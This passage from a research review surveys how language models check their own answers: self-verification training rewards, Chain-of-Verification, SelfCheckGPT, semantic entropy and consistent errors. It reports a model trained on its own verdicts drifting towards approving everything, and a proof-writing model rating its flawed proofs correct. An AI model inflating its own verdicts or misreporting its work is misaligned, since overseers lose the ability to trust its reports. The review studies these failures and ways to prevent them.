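| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models rewarded for judging answers, and never for solving problems, solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for solving them, and wrote much less. One plausible reason is that judging an answer often requires solving the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models also learned to check only when something was likely to be wrong. In support of this, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered more often from errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into unfinished solutions.

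However, the models trained to answer may have been weak baselines. On MATH-500, the two larger ones scored 59.6 and 70.9 per cent, whereas Pan and colleagues list 61.0 and 73.8 per cent for the same models without this training. The test settings differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they raise some doubt about how much the training on answers helped.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions, even though learning to judge solutions helps it solve problems. This holds for their two smaller models, but in the largest, training on answers improved the verdicts by 4.4 points, almost as much as training on verdicts did (5.0 points).

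Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 per cent, better than training on answers alone at every model size. The verdicts sometimes helped in voting too. For the smallest model, adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2 to 56.4 per cent after training on verdicts, but lowered it from 54.2 to 53.0 per cent after training on answers.

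### Rewarding an honest verdict on a proof

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so a person or program has to check the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. At first, their own proof-writing model also tended to call its proofs correct when asked to write and assess them in one reply, even where a separate verifier easily found faults.

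They therefore made honest assessment part of the reward. The verifier gives each proof a score *s* of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The model also scores its own proof, *s*′, and explains why. A further check gives the explanation a mark *m*. If the reply has the required format, the reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the model rates it worthless. A perfect proof earns 0.76 even if the model rates it worthless, and 1.0 if the model rates it perfect and properly explains why. Accurate self-assessment therefore raises the reward, but not enough to make a bad proof worth writing. Unlike in the FABSVer reward, the part for self-assessment has the same maximum for good and bad proofs, so it doesn't bias the model towards approval.

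Several safeguards keep the verifier from becoming lenient. It is a separate model while the proof-writer trains, so the proof-writer cannot raise its reward by making the verdicts more lenient. The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored. Rewarding it only for matching their scores would have let it give a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's proof scores.

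As the proof-writer improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. To label them, the system analyses each new proof many times and has the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, and full marks only if no analysis finds a valid fault. Proofs that meet neither condition go to an expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every analysis misses a flaw, the faulty proof enters the training data with full marks.

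With a large search, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Huang and Yang's loop also solved five of the six olympiad problems by prompting general-purpose models, so the contest scores alone don't show what the honesty reward added.

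A smaller test provides more direct evidence. The model made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 olympiad-level problems, revising each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached the limit on revisions. More rounds of revision raised the average quality, and the proofs the model scored highest were much better than average. However, the project's own verifier graded the proofs, and the proof-writing model had started from a copy of a verifier, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

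### New subjects, harder problems and open-ended tasks

SCoRe's training carried over from one set of short Python problems to another. After training on the first set, Gemini 1.0 Pro raised its score on the other, HumanEval, from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent by revising its answers. Before training, revising had raised it only from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent. That is a large gain, but the two sets are very similar.

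The FABSVer results apply a little more broadly, because the models were trained only on problems from the MATH collection. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows what it would have scored by giving every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict scored higher.

| Benchmark | Answers right | Verdicts right | Best blanket verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
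| MATH-500 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 77.4 (approve all) |
| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 53.1 | 76.9 | 53.1 (approve all) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0 | 70.1 | 59.0 (reject all) |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 85.8 | 86.2 (reject all) |
| Minerva (quantitative science) | 35.4 | 47.5 | 64.6 (reject all) |

The skill transferred to harder competition problems, except perhaps on the AIME, where the model's verdicts were no more accurate than rejecting every answer would have been. On Minerva, its verdicts were far less accurate than that, and the same was true of the smaller models. A change of subject seems to have hurt transfer more than an increase in difficulty did.

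*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five specialised versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then had each judge its own work in mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. All five judged better than the starting model when they saw only the final answer. This does not necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, because even a judge that approves everything scores higher when the answers are more accurate. On IFEval, the version trained on instruction-following followed instructions 90.9 per cent of the time, but only 87.4 per cent of its verdicts were right.

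When the judge also saw the full reasoning, the average score fell from 83.3 to 77.0 for the version trained on mathematics and rose to 91.1 for the one trained as a tool-using agent. The agent version improved in all four subjects, although its training covered none of them. The researchers suggest that dealing with the results of each tool call teaches a model to monitor its steps, but the evidence comes from a single small model. Training on all five domains at once lowered the score to 58.1, even though the resulting model solved problems about as well as the best combination of specialists.

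Many tasks have no single right answer. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues turned each request into a checklist, which might require a certain number of bullet points, require a mention of a particular city and ban a particular word. A verifier ticks the items that the response satisfies, and the reward is the share ticked. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as the verifier, training raised the score of Cohere's Command R7B on IFEval from 73.9 to 85.0 per cent. Fixed rules can check everything in this benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that the method works for essays or advice, where a checklist may miss what matters.

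### When the model sets its own reward

Dash and colleagues also trained Command R7B on its own verdicts about its work. Its score on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps. A model trained with a separate verifier has to change what it writes to get a higher reward. When the same parameters write and verify, training can also raise the reward by making the verdicts more generous, and here the model drifted towards approving everything.

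With a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, the score was 73.8 per cent after 200 steps. Freezing the verifier prevented the collapse, but the model learned nothing from the verdicts. To make self-verification work with the model being trained as its own verifier, Dash and colleagues sampled several verdicts per item, penalised positive verdicts on responses that had failed overall, and kept training the model on verdicts, including some with known correct labels. The best version reached 77.0 per cent after 100 steps, compared with 84.0 per cent after 200 steps with GPT-OSS 120B as the verifier. The size of the gap is uncertain because the training times differ, and the known labels were a form of external feedback.

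Rewards based on agreement fail in a similar way. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whenever an answer matched the majority of its own samples. At first this worked as well as training on the known answers, but then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. Better settings only delayed the collapse, to about 1,000 steps at most. Such training strengthens the model's existing preferences. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, using the model's confidence as the reward, the model kept its initial answer on 22 of them, whether right or wrong, and became more confident in it.

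Wrong majority answers appear to drive the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training stayed stable when the researchers removed them, though doing this requires an answer key. But He and colleagues saw no collapse with only 32 training problems, even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and always saw it with 512. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. All problems share the model's parameters, so reinforcing an answer to one shifts the answers to others. With enough problems, these shifts can build on each other until the model gives the same answer to everything. Ding prevented the collapse in a small transformer by removing the direction of change the problems shared.

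Ding's simulations show no collapse when the model starts out confident, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting kept working for Qwen models specialised in mathematics. In the same study, a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Preliminary evidence from He and colleagues suggests that self-verification can keep improving a model on tasks where checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it.

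## Does checking each claim separately catch invented facts?

Checking each claim separately can catch the invented facts that a model states because of what it has already written. It doesn't catch a fact that the model gets wrong in every context. The method, called factored verification, splits a text into single claims and has the model check each one in a fresh context that does not show the original text. Researchers mostly use it on lists, biographies and summaries, where true and false statements sit side by side. (The literature calls invented facts hallucinations.)

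### False reasons for a wrong answer

The reason for checking claims separately comes from an experiment in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, and it always was. The second was about whether a traveller could get from one city to another using 12 listed flights, which was never possible. The third was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had.

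ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before working anything out. ChatGPT got 60 per cent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 per cent wrong, and they then gave false justifications for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When asked in a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make others it would not otherwise make.

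In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false statements and GPT-4 87 per cent. GPT-4's rate was 94 per cent for questions about flights, 93 for prime numbers and 74 for senators. Only the senator questions tested memory, since the flight list was in the prompt and divisibility can be calculated. In one case GPT-4 falsely stated that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, and it repeated the claim in the new session. Every statement tested contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would reject true ones.

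Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut their error rates to 9 and 4 per cent. Reasoning models do this anyway, but a false statement can also arise partway through a chain of thought. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, studied this in two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. A larger model located the false step in each faulty chain and, if the step misstated a fact, turned that fact into a separate question. In nearly 70 per cent of the chains with a hallucination, the small model answered that question correctly. Some of those answers may have been right only because the model had another try.

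### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method of separate checking is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). One model carries out all four steps, without a search engine or other tools:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
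3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

The forms of the method differ in what the model can see during the third step. In the joint form, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt, so the draft is still in the context. The two-step form puts all the questions into a new prompt without the draft. The factored form gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either.

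In an example from the paper, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and ChatGPT's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The verification questions were about where each of them was born. Without the draft in view, the answers were Chicago, Queens (part of New York City) and Boston, so Clinton and Bloomberg came off the list and Trump stayed.

In the joint form, the model answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" just after a draft that lists her among politicians born in New York. It samples its answer *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *y*₁), where *q* is the verification question and *y*₁ is the draft. The draft can make "New York" a more probable answer, and if the model gives that answer, the check misses the mistake. In the factored form, the model answers without seeing the draft, so it samples from P(*a* | *q*). This also removes the sign that the claim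 is the model's own, and that sign can make a model more lenient.

A question that repeats the draft's claim can lead the model to agree with it, even when the claim is false. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim, whereas "Where was she born?" does not. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but it agreed when asked whether he was born on 27 July.

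### How much the separation added

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table gives scores as percentages. Two tasks asked for lists, one of people with a certain profession born in a certain city, and the other of members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films. The score for both is the share of listed items that were right. The short questions had several answers each and were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. For biographies, the score is the share of claims that an automated fact-checker with access to documents found to be supported.

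| Form | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Short questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Every form did better than the draft, and the forms that hid the draft did better than the joint form in every test. Each list type had only 55 or 56 questions, so the differences between the two-step and factored forms mean little.

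On the birthplace lists, though, the joint form gained 12 points and the best form gained 19, so most of the improvement came from asking the questions at all. One likely reason is that the questions were easier than the original task. To list politicians born in a city, a model has to recall people by birthplace, but to answer a check question, it only has to recall one named person's birthplace. Only 17 per cent of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but it answered about 70 per cent of the individual questions correctly.

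The version in the last row of the table produced the largest gain for biographies. For each verification answer, it uses a separate prompt that asks the model to compare the answer with the draft and label the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. Without these prompts, the model has to notice conflicts while it rewrites the text.

Checking also removed some correct claims. On the birthplace lists, the two-step form reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right ones by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct claims. They shrank from 16.6 claims to 12.3, and multiplying these counts by the scores shows that supported claims fell from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

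### Checking a summary against its sources

A model can check a summary without remembering the facts, because the source is available. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) studied summaries of academic papers for Elicit, a research tool. Each model received a question and eight abstracts, and wrote a summary that cited a paper for each claim. A model then checked each cited sentence separately, against only the abstracts that the sentence cited. A claim counted as hallucinated if those abstracts did not support it, even if it was true.

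Checking a claim against a study's abstract tests careful reading more than knowledge, so a model can reject a claim about an unfamiliar study. One summary stated that a 2002 study had found shorter waiting times for patients of certain British family doctors. The check found that the abstract described the study's question but gave no result.

George and Stuhlmüller first tested the method on HaluEval, a benchmark that includes summaries with subtle errors. A model split each summary into claims and estimated the probability *p* that the document supported each one. The probability that the whole summary was correct was then

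P(summary) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Multiplying the probabilities that each claim is correct to score a whole summary assumes that errors in different claims are independent. A summary with ten claims, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.60. ChatGPT classified 71.2 per cent of the summaries correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, compared with 63.3 per cent when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. GPT-4 hardly benefited, classifying 76.2 per cent correctly with separate checks and 75.5 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

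The researchers had the model revise the academic summaries using the complaints about unsupported sentences. They also reviewed about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones but only 66 per cent of the "unsupported" ones. The table therefore gives their estimates of the true number of hallucinations, which are two thirds of the number the checker reported.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, before revision | After revision | Summaries with a reported hallucination, before | After |
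|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87% | 82% |

When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in the whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of reported hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. (The paper elsewhere gives GPT-4's starting figure as 1.26, so the size of the rise is uncertain.)

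The gains from separate checks may be smaller than they look, because the same kind of automated check both produced the error reports and scored the revised summaries. About a third of the error reports were wrong, and a revision that followed a wrong report would still have counted as an improvement.

### What splitting can lose

Later tests of splitting claims, which also used source documents, gave mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) divided claims into their smallest factual parts, usually two to four, and accepted a claim only if the document supported every part. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, while the cost rose two- to fourfold. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could make no difference or make results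 worse.

A sentence can also become unclear outside its paragraph. "The following year he won the prize" does not identify the man, the year or the prize. A checker needs those details to judge the claim, and a model that adds them may get them wrong. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that a model can introduce new factual errors when it splits a text.

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they combine. Chiang (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that open-weight chat models sometimes combine facts about different people into a single biography that fits none of them, even though each sentence is true of someone. Scores that judge each claim separately overrated such texts by more than 10 per cent. Dhuliawala and colleagues both checked and scored their biographies claim by claim, so neither their method nor their score would reliably catch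 this problem.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a related weakness in checking scientific claims. Models tend to check the most prominent condition and miss claims that fail only when several conditions are taken together. The paper suggests that models may do the same when checking their own answers. The survey *SoK* (2026) found no criterion in the work it covered guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a claim can be true and still mislead.

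The number of model calls grows with the number of claims. The factored form of Chain-of-Verification takes *n* + 3 calls for *n* questions, and the explicit comparison adds another *n*. At one question per claim, a biography with 16 claims needs 35 calls, including the comparisons. Many of these can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test whether sampling many answers and comparing them would work better with the same number of calls.

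### Training a model to ask again

Models can be trained to perform the check within a single response. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on examples in which a model answers a trivia question, answers a differently worded question about the same fact, and then answers the original question again. The model gives its answer if the first and last answers agree and declines to answer if they conflict.

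In one training example, a model is asked who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answers Eisenhower. When asked which American leader was in office that year, it correctly answers Truman, but the example ends with the model declining to answer the original question. So the training teaches a model to withhold doubtful answers, but not to correct them.

The table shows results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as percentages of all questions. The models declined to answer the rest. In this version, the training skipped everything up to the last false statement in each example so the models would not learn the falsehoods.

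| Model | Right, before training | Right, after training | Wrong, before training | Wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5 | 55.5 | 40.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1 | 61.1 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 75.8 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 74.7 | 22.0 | 10.0 |

Three of these models cut their wrong answers by more than half, while their share of right answers fell by between 2 and 6 points. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The models learned from examples in which the check was independent of the first answer, but in use they write the whole sequence in one context, so the first answer is available during the check, as in the joint form of Chain-of-Verification.

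The researchers used the known answers to choose the training examples. They kept examples where the first answer was right and the last agreed with it, and examples where the first was wrong and the last conflicted with it. They discarded examples where the model gave the same wrong answer both times. The models were therefore never trained on that kind of error, and a check based on agreement would miss it.

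The training examples can come from another model, but in these tests that worked well only with a smaller model of the same family. Qwen 2.5 7B declined to answer 28 per cent of the questions after training on its own examples, 25 per cent after training on examples from Qwen 2.5 3B, and only 0.3 per cent after training on examples from Gemma 2 9B. Examples from a larger model of the same family worked less well. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 25 per cent of the questions after training on its own examples and 4 per cent after training on examples from Gemma 2 9B.

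### Facts that are wrong in every context

Language models get some facts wrong however the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions in many wordings, with varied instructions and sampling settings. For 62 per cent of the questions the models first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For another 36 per cent, every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt.

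A fresh question can help with the first group, but often doesn't. In the median case, only 13 to 17 per cent of the rewordings produced the right answer, depending on the model, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. A single check will therefore usually give another wrong answer. This can still reveal a problem if it differs from the draft, but if the two match, the check wrongly confirms the mistake.

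Letting a model answer "I don't know" helps with the second group. When Kim and colleagues told models to do this if uncertain, the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36 to 4 per cent. The models expressed doubt at least once about most of the others. A check can therefore sometimes flag an error that the model can't correct.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested eight models and found that false content in the context carried over into their answers. Having the same model check the facts in a clean context reduced this carryover by 20 to 79 per cent, with a median of 36.5 per cent. An outside validator did better, leaving false content in at most 10 per cent of cases for seven of the eight models.

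*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification on questions about chemicals and materials, using Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Errors in molecular formulas fell only from 21.7 to 18.8 per cent, and errors in space groups, which describe the symmetry of crystals, rose from 5.8 to 6.0 per cent. The method used four calls per answer, so the model must have answered all the verification questions together, as in the two-step form. Before verification, GPT-5.5 got only 1 per cent of the formulas wrong, which left almost nothing to correct, but Qwen3 got 46 per cent wrong.

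The models made no errors in the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58 per cent wrong for the most recent ones. When a program checked the formulas against a chemical database and gave the models the correct value for each mismatch, the error rate fell from 22 to 4 per cent. Without the database, a model checking the formula of a new drug has to recall the same fact it needed for its draft.

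## Does agreement among repeated answers show that a claim is true?

When a model repeatedly gives the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is true, but far from proof. Disagreement is more informative, because answers that contradict each other cannot all be right. Chain-of-Verification compares a draft with one fresh answer to each check question, and other methods compare many fresh answers, all without an outside source.

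A fact that a model has learned should recur across repeated samples, while an invented claim should vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi appears so often in training data that a model gives "footballer" a high probability and writes it nearly every time. The model has not learned about any particular John Smith, so it spreads the probability over many professions and may write a different one in each sample.

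### Comparing a text with other versions of itself

SelfCheckGPT applies this to each sentence of a longer text:

1. The model writes the main text at temperature zero.
2. It writes 20 more texts from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A judge model reads each sentence of the main text alongside each of the 20 samples, and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
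4. The average is the sentence's score. If 17 of the 20 samples do not support a sentence and 3 do, it scores 0.85, which suggests that the model invented it.

Four other versions replace the judge with different comparisons. One of the least compute-intensive finds which word in the sentence appears least often across all the samples.

For the main test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators checked 1,908 sentences and found false information in 73 per cent. The table gives the area under each detector's precision–recall curve as a percentage. This area is the detector's average precision over all levels of recall. The last column covers entirely false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented.

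| Method | False sentences | Accurate sentences | Entirely false sentences in mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a judge model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 |
| The same judge, given a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 73.1 | 65.3 |

Guessing scores 73.0 when most sentences are false, so the score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. The last column is closer to the usual problem of finding a few invented claims among many true ones, and an outside source helped much more there. Also, GPT-3 wrote the passages, but ChatGPT judged them. In a smaller test with four samples, GPT-3 was a slightly worse judge of its own passages than ChatGPT was. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT's.

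### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much their meanings differ. The aim is to detect confabulations, which are claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

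The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together when the question is about the capital of France.
3. A program works out the probability *p* of each cluster by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in it and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If those probabilities are not available, it uses the cluster's share of the ten answers.
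4. It calculates the entropy over the clusters:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose six of the ten answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. Using the shares, the semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings have the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, so a model that repeats a mistake ten times gets the same score as one that gives the correct answer ten times.

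Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, which means that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about 79% of pairs. Entropy calculated from the wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

Clustering can also fail by separating answers that are compatible. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate clusters and raised a false alarm.

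For biographies, the researchers split the text into claims, as factored verification does. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Measuring the entropy over these answers and the original claim was a better way to find false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test covered 150 claims about 21 people.

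### When every sample repeats the mistake

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In a pilot study by Li, Dai and Li (2026), reported in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Llama 3 8B answered questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia, ten times each. For about 12 per cent of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. Semantic entropy would miss more than these, because a model can also repeat a mistake in different words.

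Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, which selects errors that do not vary. Asking the model whether its answer was true usually did better, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, so a direct check can provide some information when sampling provides none.

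Tan and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the bigger models' errors. They sampled at temperature 0.5, and a higher temperature would probably have reduced the agreement somewhat.

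Training on human preferences seems to make models more likely to give the same answer each time they are asked a question. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten meant the same thing for 40 per cent of the questions. The figure was 1 per cent for Qwen3 14B before it was trained as an assistant. The 40 per cent includes correct answers, and it depends heavily on the method used to group answers by meaning. A different clustering method gave 79 per cent.

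Strong agreement can be especially misleading on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 samples on AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, taking 50 samples per question in each run. In one set of GPQA results, agreement was high in 77 per cent of the entries, and 48 per cent of those, or more than a third of all entries, had the wrong answer.

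Li and colleagues tried to make errors vary more by fine-tuning models on several wordings of each right answer. The best version of this method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD from 0.705 to 0.759. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers reached 0.720, so the varied wording accounts for most of the gain. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803.

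### Does a different model make the same mistake?

A second model may not make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. To exploit this difference, they trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Combining it with a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on a set of science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The classifiers learned from labelled answers, so this method relies on outside help.

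*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got one of its multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

The 87 per cent overlap figure covers only models that got the question wrong, while the 9.6 per cent figure also counts questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions also present every model with the same few tempting wrong answers. The vote lost to the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it counted weaker models equally, though identifying the best model requires an answer key.

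### After the first invented claim

In a long text, one false statement can lead to others, as in the snowballing experiments. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, asked whether a model's own uncertainty still reveals the later ones. He compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a larger Qwen3 model, which served as the reference. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement between them is

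δ(*x*) = ln *p*_M(*x*) − ln *p*_O(*x*)

where *p*_M is the smaller model's probability for the token and *p*_O is the reference model's. The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, is the bias. The variance of δ is the risk, a measure of how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the tokens that the model might choose. Together they make up the average squared disagreement:

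average of δ² = bias² + risk

Suppose the next token can only be A or B. The smaller model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives 0.99 and 0.01. Then δ is −0.10 for A and 2.30 for B, so the bias is 0.14, its square is 0.02, and the risk is 0.52. The two models agree closely about A, but the smaller model is ten times as likely as the reference to write B. The smaller model's entropy is 0.33 nats. If the reference had also given 0.9 and 0.1, the risk would have been zero, but this entropy would have been the same. The smaller model's probabilities alone therefore don't determine the risk.

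When a model began its first false claim, its entropy, bias and risk all jumped. Entropy lost half of its rise in less than one token, while risk took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. So the model briefly looked confident again while it still diverged from the reference. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both measures settled about a tenth above their earlier levels.

Chakrabarti then calculated semantic entropy for claims that Claude had identified as false by searching the web. It was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were about 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,900 first ones.

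The scoring method may explain part of this drop. For each claim, Chakrabarti took 25 other responses to the same prompt, and an entailment model labeled each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. These responses started from scratch, so the first false claim was not in their context. A follow-on claim may be so specific that no other response mentions it. The model would then label all 25 responses "neither", and the entropy would be 0. SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim a score near its maximum, because no sample supports it. The comparison also covers only false claims, so it shows that the signal is weaker for follow-on claims but not how many a detector would miss.

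The split into bias and risk depends on the reference model, which is stronger but can also be wrong. If both models have learned the same falsehood, they barely disagree, so the risk is close to zero even though the claim is false. The pattern after a first false claim held when Chakrabarti used a larger Qwen3 model or DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, although with DeepSeek-V3 the risk fell back by half of its rise in about 1.5 tokens on average.

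Chakrabarti also used the stronger reference model to adjust the smaller model's token probabilities during generation, which lowered the risk without changing the bias. This reduced the rate of false claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 per cent across six models from three families, which is good evidence that the risk contributes to later errors. But the method requires running both models together, and he chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

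### What more samples can tell

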